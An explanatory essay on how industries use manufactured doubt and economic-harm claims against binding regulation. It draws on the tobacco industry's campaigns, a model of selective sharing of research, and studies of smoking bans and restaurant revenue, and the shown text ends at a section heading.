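# Manufactured doubt and economic-harm claims in industry campaigns against binding technology regulation

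## The two arguments against a binding rule, and how to judge them

A binding rule is a law, treaty duty or regulation that a government can enforce by penalty. Industries that face a new one often argue that the evidence of harm is too weak to justify action, and that the rule would damage the economy of the country or region that adopts it. Tobacco is the best-known case. The epidemiologist David Michaels, writing in Nieman Reports, describes similar campaigns over lead, mercury, vinyl chloride, beryllium and many pesticides. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications and found that eight industries, including gambling and pharmaceuticals, had repeatedly tried to influence science or its use in policy. Campaigners now compare technology firms with these industries. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland,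 2025), for example, makes the comparison for social media and AI companies.

Such comparisons are accusations of bad faith, and each one needs its own evidence. Companies often know their own costs better than regulators do, and early evidence of harm is sometimes limited.

### Voluntary promises, enforceable duties and the value of delay

Under a voluntary commitment, the firm chooses the wording, judges its own compliance, and can drop the promise when a competitor gains ground. An enforceable duty takes those choices away and adds penalties. Preferring a voluntary commitment can still be reasonable, because a legislature that writes technical detail into law may get it wrong and need years to correct it.

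But a promise can also help firms politically by weakening support for regulation. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, whereas the working-paper version (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2017) had reported an effect only when nearly all did. An industry-wide code may therefore reduce support for stricter regulation considerably, even where one firm's pledge would have little effect. Experiments of this kind cannot settle whether a legislature would have acted without the code.

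Delay is worth money even to a firm that expects to lose in the end. Suppose an industry earns $500 million a year in profit from a practice that a rule would end, and a campaign of lawyers, studies and advertising costs $40 million. A two-year postponement preserves $1 billion in profit, ignoring interest. The campaign's expected gain exceeds its cost if it has better than a 4 per cent chance of winning those two years ($40 million divided by $1 billion). At a 25 per cent chance, the expected gain is $210 million after costs. The campaign can therefore make financial sense even if nobody in the company believes that the rule is bad for the public or that the campaign will probably succeed.

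Estimates from real lobbying fit this arithmetic. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, studied 538 energy policies before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. A group that lobbied alone would have had to spend $3 million or more to shift a policy's chance of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points. At $3 million, the group would break even if the policy was worth $250 million to it, and Kang put the average return on lobbying at 137 to 152 per cent. Where supporters and opponents both lobbied, their efforts partly cancelled out; on average, lobbying changed a policy's chances by only 0.05 percentage points. The policies included a solar tax credit and a permission to produce gas offshore, so the estimate covers lobbying for favours as well as lobbying against rules.

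Estimates for a single large bill can be very different. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which passed the House but failed in the Senate, would have capped US greenhouse-gas emissions and let firms trade permits. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. Meng and Rode estimated that the lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55 to 42 per cent, and that firms expecting losses lobbied more effectively than firms expecting gains, according to a UC Santa Barbara summary of their work. Their estimates and Kang's both come from models, since nobody can observe the chance a bill would have had without lobbyists.

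### How doubt and predicted cost work together

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty about a harm that an interested party creates or exaggerates on purpose, rather than uncertainty that informed and disinterested people share. Purpose is hard to prove. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, also include deliberate misrepresentation in their definition and concede that an outsider cannot always determine intent. Few companies have left evidence as plain as the 1969 tobacco memorandum with the words "doubt is our product".

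An economic-harm claim is a claim that a rule would reduce a country's or region's jobs, output, tax revenue, investment or competitiveness. A firm's complaint about only its own profits does not count.

Manufactured doubt lowers the estimated benefit of a rule, while claims of economic harm raise its estimated cost. Let *B* be the value of the harm that a rule would prevent if the harm is real, *p* the probability that it is real, and *C* the cost of the rule. On a plain cost–benefit view, the rule is worth having when *p* × *B* exceeds *C*. Suppose *B* is $10 billion, *p* is 0.8 and *C* is $3 billion. The rule then has a net benefit of $5 billion. If a campaign persuades legislators that *p* is only 0.5, the net benefit falls to $2 billion. If it instead persuades them that *C* is $6 billion, the net benefit is also $2 billion. If it does both, the rule falls $1 billion short, so a campaign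 can defeat the rule without fully winning either argument.

Doubt also makes waiting look prudent, because more research might settle the matter. Whether waiting is prudent depends partly on how much harm, if any, accumulates in the meantime.

*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) traced this two-sided case through 65 papers on the tobacco industry's resistance to taxes and marketing restrictions. The companies exaggerated a policy's costs to retailers, farmers and the treasury, denied its health benefits, and left out the wider economic gains from a healthier population. When they mentioned their own losses, they presented them as losses to society. Others often made the case for them. In a 1989 document, Philip Morris described the need to "talk in a variety of voices", including those of independent scientists and smokers. Researchers have since applied the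 model to other industries. For example, *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions* (2025) used it to study food companies' submissions to the Scottish government.

Ulucanlar and colleagues began by rejecting the assumption that companies deal openly and honestly with governments, and they sorted arguments by type. Their model puts a forecast of lost jobs in the same category whether or not the jobs later disappear, so anyone who uses it needs other evidence to judge whether the forecast was accurate.

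### The main techniques

Industry funding influences research largely through the choice of question. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* (2025) acknowledges that corporate money has helped many branches of science, but gives the example of the sugar industry, which paid for work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up dental plaque. This drew attention away from eating less sugar, and could do so even if every study was accurate. Choices of question, design and publication can together produce a funding effect, the statistical tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder.

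A company can also demand more proof than the subject allows. Tobacco companies promoted a standard under which regulators would disregard any study that found exposure no more than doubled the risk (a relative risk of two or less). As Legg and colleagues point out, the relative risk from second-hand smoke is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the standard would have excluded the evidence whatever its quality. Michaels argues in Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* that governments should act on the best evidence available. If London's officials had demanded certainty about cholera, he writes, they might have waited another thirty years, until scientists identified the bacterium.

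The other argument, that a rule would harm the economy, often relies on commissioned studies. A trade association pays a consultancy or an accountancy firm to estimate the jobs or tax revenue at risk, then passes the report to ministers and the press. These ex ante estimates are made before the rule applies, and they can be higher or lower than ex post estimates, which measure the cost afterwards. Industries have also tried to change how rules are made. British American Tobacco, together with chemical and fossil fuel companies, promoted EU reforms that included business impact assessments, because it thought they would make public health rules harder to pass.

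A front group appears independent, but the industry whose case it argues funds or directs it. Ulucanlar and colleagues counted at least 15 tobacco front groups. In one of their examples, R.J. Reynolds set up both a group against cigarette smuggling and a company that maintained its own smuggling networks in Canada. The industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax rise reversed. Open alliances differ because a restaurant owner or a trade union may share the industry's view for reasons of its own.

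When a firm threatens to relocate, it ties the economic-harm claim to a specific number of jobs. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Tactics*, a reference page by researchers critical of the industry, lists such threats alongside offers to invest in a politician's home area. Only the firm knows whether it means the threat, at least until the rule passes and the firm either moves the factory or keeps it where it is.

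Lawsuits can stop a rule, and they can deter or delay one even if the industry doesn't win. A government may delay or drop a rule because it fears being sued, which is known as regulatory chill. One British American Tobacco document recommended using trade-law arguments to lobby governments even where these were "not conclusive in themselves". In Canada, tobacco companies invoked trade agreements and delayed large health warnings on packs by 11 months.

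A government can accept an industry's offer to regulate itself instead of passing a law. In Uzbekistan in 1994, British American Tobacco got a voluntary advertising code adopted in place of planned legislation.

Companies combine these techniques according to what they can still achieve. They first try to defeat the rule, then to delay or weaken it. They may also seek preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides those of lower ones, so that a state legislature can stop towns from acting. Opposition can continue after a rule becomes law. *Looking back and planning ahead* (2025) examines the arguments that accompanied New Zealand's repeal of tobacco measures it had already enacted.

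### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about company motives comes from internal company documents that courts, leaks or whistleblowers have made public. According to Smith and McDaniel's (2016) commentary on the tobacco model, someone leaked a few thousand papers to a tobacco-control researcher in 1994, and a settlement between the industry and the attorneys general of 46 US states released millions more from 1998. The archive of these papers now holds over 14 million documents, and no other industry's internal documents have been released on that scale.

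The record is less complete elsewhere. Jones and Sunderland, who argue for regulation, cite several Meta whistleblowers who said in 2025 that managers and lawyers had shut down research into harms to children. Lobbying registers, such as the one a 1995 US law requires, show who paid lobbyists and roughly for what, but not what the client believed. Later measurements can test a prediction without access to company files, but they come years after the vote.

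This record over-represents industries that lost in court. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their five cases partly because others had already documented them well, and avoided companies with ongoing litigation. Legg and colleagues found all 19 of their categories of strategy in tobacco and only 10 in gambling, but they warn that a gap means evidence is missing, not that the industry was inactive. Companies have also limited what a court could find. Lawyers advised British American Tobacco against doing research in countries such as Canada and Germany, where the results might help plaintiffs. The record is also likely to miss industries that raised an honest doubt and turned out to be right, a bias that gets less attention. Such an industry is unlikely to have been forced to open its archive, and few scholars will have written its history.

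### Four tests

An interested party can be right. *Manufacturing Consent*, from the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, argues that accusations of "manufacturing doubt" can silence legitimate dissent, on which science depends. This is a strong objection to any method that only counts tactics. Goldberg and Vandenberg identified 28 tactics, five of which appeared in all their cases: attacking study design, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using hyperbolic language and influencing government. A company with an honest grievance against a bad study would use at least three of those five. Goldberg and Vandenberg also call the five the most effective, but they inferred this from how often the tactics occurred and did not measure their effect on opinion or law.

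Four questions are better at distinguishing an honest campaign from a dishonest one, and they apply equally to campaigns for a rule. Because the questions are about good faith, a claim that fails all four can still be true, and only independent evidence can settle whether it is.

1. Did internal knowledge contradict public claims? This comes closest to proving intent, because it separates a lie from a mistake. It requires internal documents, and for a company that has never had to disclose any the answer is "unknown", which counts neither for nor against it.

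2. Was the funding hidden? Concealment suggests that the sponsor expected its name to weaken the message, and it deprives readers of a reason to look harder at the work. Disclosure does not make a study sound.

3. Could the method have found a result unwelcome to the funder? A study that adds up compliance costs and omits benefits cannot find that a rule pays for itself. Sometimes the decisive step comes earlier. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's US lobbying organisation, declined to study how children saw smoking because it doubted that the results would suit it.

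4. Was the claim dropped when the facts came in? Honest forecasters miss too, and a single wrong prediction proves little. Repeating the same forecast for the next town or country after measurements have contradicted it is harder to excuse. For a recent rule there may be nothing to measure yet, and if the claim succeeded in stopping the rule, the cost it predicted can never be observed there at all.

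## Cigarettes and lung cancer: how doubt was produced

From the end of 1953 until the late 1990s, the main American cigarette companies jointly told the public that nobody had proved that smoking caused disease. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had known this was false and that the campaign was a fraud. The companies' internal documents are now public, so historians can compare what executives and their advisers wrote to each other with what they told smokers at the time.

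### What the companies faced in 1953

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper on the association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed it in 1950, as *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported the same association in Britain that year. These studies compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people, so a sceptic could still argue that some other difference between smokers and non-smokers caused the disease.

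In 1953 doctors at Sloan-Kettering painted mice with cigarette tar, and the mice developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) explains that the public was ready for the news because *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, had run an article called "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952.

In mid-December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought the chief executives of all but one of the major cigarette companies to the Plaza Hotel in New York to meet the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. (Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to the 14th, PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th.) John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

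### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. *TIRC Announced*, an archive copy of the text, credits it to 14 tobacco companies and trade associations. They told readers that research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to fund research through a new joint committee.

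Eleven days earlier, a Hill & Knowlton memorandum had referred to "a serious problem of public relations". A public relations firm might describe almost any client's trouble that way, so the phrase does not show that anyone thought cigarettes were deadly. A paper from February 1953 is more damaging. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for his employer and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. The company signed the Frank Statement eleven months later.

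Several sentences in the advertisement were nevertheless true, or close to it. Lung cancer does have more than one cause, and experts still disagreed in 1954. Some continued to disagree for years, including R.A. Fisher, the leading statistician of his day, who suggested that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Fisher took fees from the British tobacco industry, but he had a long record of independent work and his scientific objection was a real one. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered it in 1959. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a hidden trait explains the whole difference, then the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

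In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the federal fraud case against the tobacco companies, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus on smoking and lung cancer before 1964. She still found that the companies' denials in the 1950s were false, because their own documents showed that they recognised the link. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer in some sense. The American companies' research committee continued to treat this as unproven.

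### What the research committee funded

C.C. Little, a respected geneticist, headed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964), which had a board of outside scientists. Hill & Knowlton ran it for the tobacco companies. The committee's associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. In its first year, the committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers.

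Over four decades it spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on grants to university scientists studying heredity, viruses and the basic biology of cancer. A lot of this research was good but had little to do with whether cigarettes were dangerous. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The finding was correct, and it helped cigarette companies because it pointed to another cause.

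Kessler found that company executives and lawyers directed joint research, including "Special Projects" and a series of special accounts that the lawyers administered. Some of the ordinary grants produced unwelcome results. In the early 1970s, Freddy Homburger found growths in the larynxes of hamsters that had breathed smoke. Homburger said the Council pressed him not to call them cancer and then ended his funding.

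The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the controversy depended on such ties between the industry and universities. A professor who calls for more research, perhaps honestly and even correctly, is much more credible than a company that denies its product kills.

### Why true findings can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues, philosophers of science, built a mathematical model to show how an industry can mislead people without a single false result. Scientists in the model choose between two actions. They know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but they know only that its success rate is either slightly above or slightly below A's. For smoking, B could represent giving up cigarettes and success could represent staying healthy, although the model's numbers do not come from medical data.

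Each scientist begins with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times in each round, and the others use A, which produces no new evidence about B. The scientists share results with their neighbours in a network and revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence.

Suppose B's success rate is either 0.6 or 0.4. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with six successes in ten trials has two more successes than failures, so it multiplies the odds by 2.25 (1.5 times 1.5) and raises a person's confidence in B from 50 to 69 per cent. A study with four successes would instead lower that person's confidence from 50 to 31 per cent.

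Policy makers in the model run no trials. They start out sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists, and update their beliefs in the same way the scientists do. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. In many simulations, the scientists became more than 99 per cent sure that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

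The propagandist needs studies that got the wrong result by chance, and small studies do so far more often. If B's true success rate is 0.6, a study of 10 trials has a 16.6 per cent chance of showing fewer than half successes, under the binomial distribution, and a study of 100 trials has a 1.7 per cent chance.

Now give an industry enough money for 1,000 trials and let it publish only the studies it likes.

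| Trials per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 16.6% | about 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost nil | almost none |

If the industry runs ten studies of 100 trials each, it has an 84 per cent chance of having nothing to publish. If it divides the same 1,000 trials into 100 studies of ten, it can expect about 17 publishable studies, in which B appears to succeed only 36 per cent of the time. An undecided reader who saw all 1,000 trials would be practically certain that B was better, but one who saw only those 17 studies would conclude that the odds against B being better were more than 100 million to one.

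The industry does not need to pay for the trials. Suppose 100 independent scientists run the ten-trial studies, and the industry publicises only the 17 or so that suit it. An average unselected study contains two more successes than failures, and it takes about 24 of them to offset the industry's selection. A policy maker must therefore follow more than 24 of the 100 scientists to tend towards the truth. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the real difference. If B's true rate is 0.55 and the alternative is 0.45, the policy maker must follow about 79 of the 100.

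Weatherall and colleagues conclude that propagandists do not need fraud, and that selectively sharing other people's research is cheaper and safer than producing biased research, and often more effective. Adding scientists can make matters worse if policy makers still listen to the same few, because the propagandist has more stray results to choose from. Balanced journalism was less harmful in the model. When a reporter shared one study from each side in every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly.

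American broadcasters worked under such a rule, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987. The tobacco industry used it to demand airtime for its side. In 1967, however, the Federal Communications Commission applied the doctrine to cigarette commercials and required stations to carry anti-smoking messages.

The model makes strong assumptions. Its policy makers give the propagandist's results the same weight as anyone else's, even though they all point one way. They can also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist's effect was weaker but did not disappear. The scientists in the model honestly report all their results, and the averages exclude runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer (at most 10 per cent of runs). The model also leaves out lobbying, advertising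 and addiction. The results show that selective sharing could have misled the public about smoking, and Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical evidence to argue that it did.

The model also fits some parts of the tobacco story better than others. In the model, a propagandist struggles when the true effect is large, and the effect of smoking on lung cancer is very large. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers had 29 studies that compared lung cancer patients with other people and seven that followed smokers and non-smokers over time, and the evidence overwhelmingly linked smoking to lung cancer. The industry had few contrary studies of smokers to publicise, which may explain why so much of its money went to other causes of cancer. Second-hand smoke raises an individual's risk by much less, so more studies find no effect by chance.

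### The pack warning and the 1969 memorandum

The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 stated that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but it described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. Six months earlier, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had written privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The company did not give the Surgeon General's advisers the nicotine research that its parent, British American Tobacco, had commissioned.

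The Federal Trade Commission then proposed to require warnings on packs and in advertisements that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer. Congress passed a weaker law instead. From January 1966 each pack carried the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law required no warning in advertisements and barred the Commission from requiring one until mid-1969. The companies accepted the mild federal warning, and a preemption clause in the law stopped states and cities from requiring their own health warnings on packs, which could have been stronger and different in every state.

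The tobacco companies also used Congress's cigarette labelling law as a defence when the federal government later sued them for fraud, arguing that it barred the suit. The court rejected the argument in 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, a chronology of the case.

Someone at Brown & Williamson wrote the archive's best-known document, a memorandum, in 1969, when the ban on requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements was about to expire and regulators wanted cigarette commercials off the air. The author called doubt the company's product and "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. The memorandum is strong evidence of a deliberate plan to create controversy, but weaker evidence of what its author believed about smoking, because the author also wrote in the same passage that people in the business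 recognised a real controversy and that a public debate would let them present "the real facts". The author also conceded that the company had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for people.

In a May 1972 memorandum, Fred Panzer, a Tobacco Institute executive, described the industry's approach over nearly twenty years as a "holding strategy" that created doubt about the charge that smoking harmed health but did not deny it. Some executives did deny it publicly. Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a television interviewer in January 1971 that he did not accept that cigarettes were hazardous.

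### Second-hand smoke and "sound science"

In January 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had higher rates of lung cancer. The finding threatened the industry's argument that smokers were adults who chose their own risks. It also gave governments a reason to restrict smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and the industry would make its main economic-harm claims about those restrictions. The Tobacco Institute responded with newspaper advertisements that featured a statistician's criticism of the study. That July a lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote a note of a conversation with the German industry's scientific director, who said that Hirayama was correct and that the Institute had known this when it published its attack. The note is hearsay about what the Institute knew, but it shows that a senior industry scientist disagreed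 with the public line and that an American company knew of his view.

The US Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen at the end of 1992. Within weeks, a Philip Morris executive said the company's overriding objective was to discredit the agency's report. The public relations firm APCO then set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition for Philip Morris. The coalition presented itself as a group of scientists, businesses and citizens concerned about poor science in regulation generally. It took up many subjects besides tobacco, recruited members with grievances of their own, and did not advertise who had paid to create it. It was a front group, although some members were probably sincere and may not have known who had paid for it.

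The industry reasonably complained that the EPA had used a 90 per cent confidence interval where many researchers would use 95 per cent, which made it easier to call a result statistically significant. A federal judge in North Carolina threw out much of the assessment in 1998, partly for reasons of this kind. An appeals court reversed him in 2002 without ruling on the statistics, because it held that the report was not an agency action courts could review. Later research supported the EPA's conclusion. The coalition went well beyond the complaint about the confidence interval, and Philip Morris also promoted the relative-risk threshold described earlier.

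### The 1998 settlement and the 2006 judgment

In the mid-1990s American states began suing the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The companies promised roughly $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on marketing. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that the agreement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The agreement also required the companies to put documents from the litigation online, and the University of California, San Francisco now hosts them in a public library.

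The federal government filed its own suit in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law that Congress had aimed at organised crime. The trial court soon dismissed the claims for past medical costs. An appeals court later ruled that RICO orders must address future conduct. FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* explains that the government therefore could not recover past profits either. In July 2004 the trial court found that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents, and fined the company $2.75 million.

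Kessler heard the case without a jury and published an opinion of nearly 1,700 pages on 17 August 2006. She found that the conspiracy began with the Plaza Hotel meeting (CNNMoney, 2006). She also found a scheme to defraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged, including the health effects of smoking. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

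In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability and sent parts of the remedy back to the trial court. The decision matters for any later campaign of this type because it held that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker intends it to create a false belief, and that constitutional protection for free speech and for petitioning the government does not cover deliberate deception. The court did not retry the facts, and could overturn the trial court's findings only if they were clearly wrong.

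Kessler did not order the companies to pay for past conduct. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", required the companies to publish corrective statements, and extended public access to their litigation documents by 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that the statements appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals.

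### How much delay the campaign caused

Historians who blame the campaign for delay usually speak of decades, without estimating how many years the campaign itself added. The dates give only an upper limit of 34 years, from the scientific consensus of 1964 to the 1998 settlement. The campaign ran throughout that period but cannot account for all of it, because many doctors and legislators smoked, cigarettes are addictive, and tobacco companies gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that change might have been slow even without the campaign.

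Public bodies also slowed action on smoking. The National Cancer Institute invited the companies to help it design a less hazardous cigarette, assuming they wanted one. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* blames government, universities and health organisations, as well as the industry, for preferring endless research to action. The industry's campaign encouraged that preference, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of those institutions. The evidence still persuaded many smokers, since cigarette consumption per American adult peaked in 1963 and then began a long decline.

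The 2006 judgment does not settle whether the campaign succeeded, because the fraud laws also punish schemes that fail. The government had to show that the false statements would matter to a reasonable person, but not that anyone had acted on them. Other countries are a poor comparison, because the companies had similar organisations in Britain and elsewhere.

Delay is easier to measure in a single proceeding. While the EPA was preparing its assessment of second-hand smoke, Philip Morris planned to slow the work by putting "sand in the gears", and Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia, helped carry out the plan. Researchers who worked from the company's documents estimated that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years.

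## Smoking bans and restaurant revenue: an economic claim put to the test

Tobacco companies and many restaurant owners predicted that smoking bans would drive customers away from restaurants and bars and destroy thousands of jobs. Researchers can check this prediction more easily than most economic-harm claims because towns and states adopted similar rules at different times, and tax offices already recorded restaurant and bar sales. By August 2001, 234 American communities required every workplace to be smoke-free (Tiezzi, 2009, *The Economic Impact of Clean Indoor Air Laws*), while many others still allowed smoking.

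### The predictions and the hospitality associations

In 1987 Beverly Hills, California, repealed a ban on smoking in restaurants, partly because opponents claimed that it had cut restaurant revenue by 30 per cent, a claim that later proved unfounded. *Review of the quality of studies on the economic effects* (Scollo, Lal and colleagues, 2003) reports that tobacco companies and their allies have predicted serious losses from such laws ever since. In Britain, the head of the Restaurant Association said that a ban could lead to the loss of £346 million in revenue and more than 45,000 jobs. Both figures came from a 1998 postal questionnaire that 351 restaurateurs answered, according to The Caterer's *RA hits back at MSP over call for ban on smoking*.

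A restaurant owner makes a more sympathetic opponent of a smoking ban than a cigarette company. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of the hospitality industry to maintain smoking*, Dearlove, Bialous and Glantz used the industry's internal documents to show how Philip Morris and other companies gave money to existing hospitality associations. Where no association would cooperate, the industry created a front group. The industry funded and worked with more than 65 hospitality groups in the United States, according to *Hotel smoking policies and their implementation*.

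From 1989 Philip Morris offered these groups an alternative to bans, "accommodation", which meant ventilation and separate smoking areas. The international hotel and restaurant association ran the programme abroad. *The so-called "Spanish model"* reports that Philip Morris's regulatory affairs department funded, planned and supervised it, with the stated aim of encouraging self-regulation.

Many restaurant customers smoked, and owners had their own reasons to worry about smoking bans. Dearlove and colleagues therefore go too far when they advise health campaigners to assume that organised restaurant associations, with rare exceptions, are in effect the tobacco industry. The trade was also divided. In New South Wales, a restaurant association representative supported workplace bans and complained about the political influence of pubs and clubs, according to *Political dynamics promoting the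 incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*.

### The Hong Kong forecast of 2001

In June 2001 the Hong Kong government proposed to ban smoking in all restaurants, bars and karaoke venues. That September, before the public consultation closed, the Hong Kong Catering Industry Association released a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm KPMG. KPMG predicted that the ban would reduce catering receipts by HK$7.9 billion and eliminate 21,500 jobs. McGhee, Hedley and Lam state in *How to critique consultancy reports?* that the tobacco industry funded the report. Scollo and colleagues state that the report did not disclose its funding, but that they found firm evidence that its authors collaborated with tobacco companies.

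KPMG had interviewed customers in restaurants and bars about their spending and asked how a ban would change it. Public health researchers at the University of Hong Kong, whom the government asked to appraise the work, objected that such a survey picks up too many frequent customers and misses everyone who stays away because of the smoke. If half the population eats out six times a week and the other half once, six of every seven customers belong to the first group, and a survey taken at the tables will put the average at 5.3 meals a week instead of the true 3.5. KPMG's respondents spent HK$1,426 a week on eating and drinking out. The official household survey gave HK$434, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Report on Public Consultation on the Proposed Legislative Amendments* (2002).

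McGhee and colleagues then took data from a random sample of residents and deliberately introduced the errors they suspected. They got almost the same results as KPMG, which had forecast a 10.6 per cent fall in revenue. When they analysed the same data properly, they predicted a 5 per cent rise.

The reconstruction is good evidence that such errors could have produced KPMG's figure. The predicted rise deserves much less confidence, because it also depends on what people said they would do. In a separate government survey, 30 per cent of tourists said they would visit Hong Kong more often under a smoke-free policy, which is hard to believe. Local before-and-after data cannot exist while a law is still a proposal, as McGhee and colleagues acknowledge, so evidence from places that already had bans was the better guide.

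KPMG's findings varied with the client and the method. In *KPMG Conflicting Reports*, Middleton (2009), a Hong Kong anti-smoking campaigner, quotes the firm's representative telling legislators that people who never ate out would make no significant difference to the results. Two years after that statement, KPMG's British firm published a survey in which 40 per cent of people who never went to pubs said a ban would make them more inclined to go. KPMG also worked for the City of Ottawa and found no sign that the city's ban had harmed the trade. Middleton adds that official data proved the Hong Kong forecast wrong by a wide margin, but growth in total receipts alone cannot prove this, because receipts might have grown faster without the ban.

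### The 2003 review of 97 studies

Scollo and colleagues looked for every English-language study of the question through August 2002, including unpublished ones on tobacco company websites. They found 104 and included 97. Two of the researchers independently classified each study's methods and conclusion, as did a third person who did not know who had paid for the studies or what the review was for. All three agreed on the conclusion of every study but one.

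They judged quality by four criteria that the researcher Michael Siegel had proposed in 1992:

1. The study uses objective data, such as tax receipts or employment statistics.
2. It includes all the data since the ban and several years of data from before it.
3. It uses regression or another statistical method to separate the ban's effect from long-term trends and random fluctuation.
4. It controls for the general state of the economy.

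Only 21 of the 97 studies met all four criteria. None of the 21 found a loss, and four found a gain. The results by source of funding were as follows:

| | Tobacco industry or groups it funded | Other known funders | Funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 31 | 60 | 6 |
| Concluded that bans cause losses | 29 | 0 | 6 |
| Used objective data | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| Met all four criteria | 0 | 21 | 0 |
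| Peer-reviewed | 1 | 23 | 0 |

About a quarter of the studies (24 of 97) were peer-reviewed. The only peer-reviewed study to report a loss had tobacco funding and relied on subjective data. The two tobacco-funded studies that did not report a loss stated no conclusion, so the reviewers classified them by their results.

The review's abstract overstates one result by claiming that the tobacco industry supported every study that found a loss. The full text attributes 29 of the 35 to the industry and lists the funding of the other six as missing. Some of the other known funders also had an interest in the result. Massachusetts's tobacco-control programme, for instance, paid for several of the studies that found no loss.

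### How a study can find a loss that the ban did not cause

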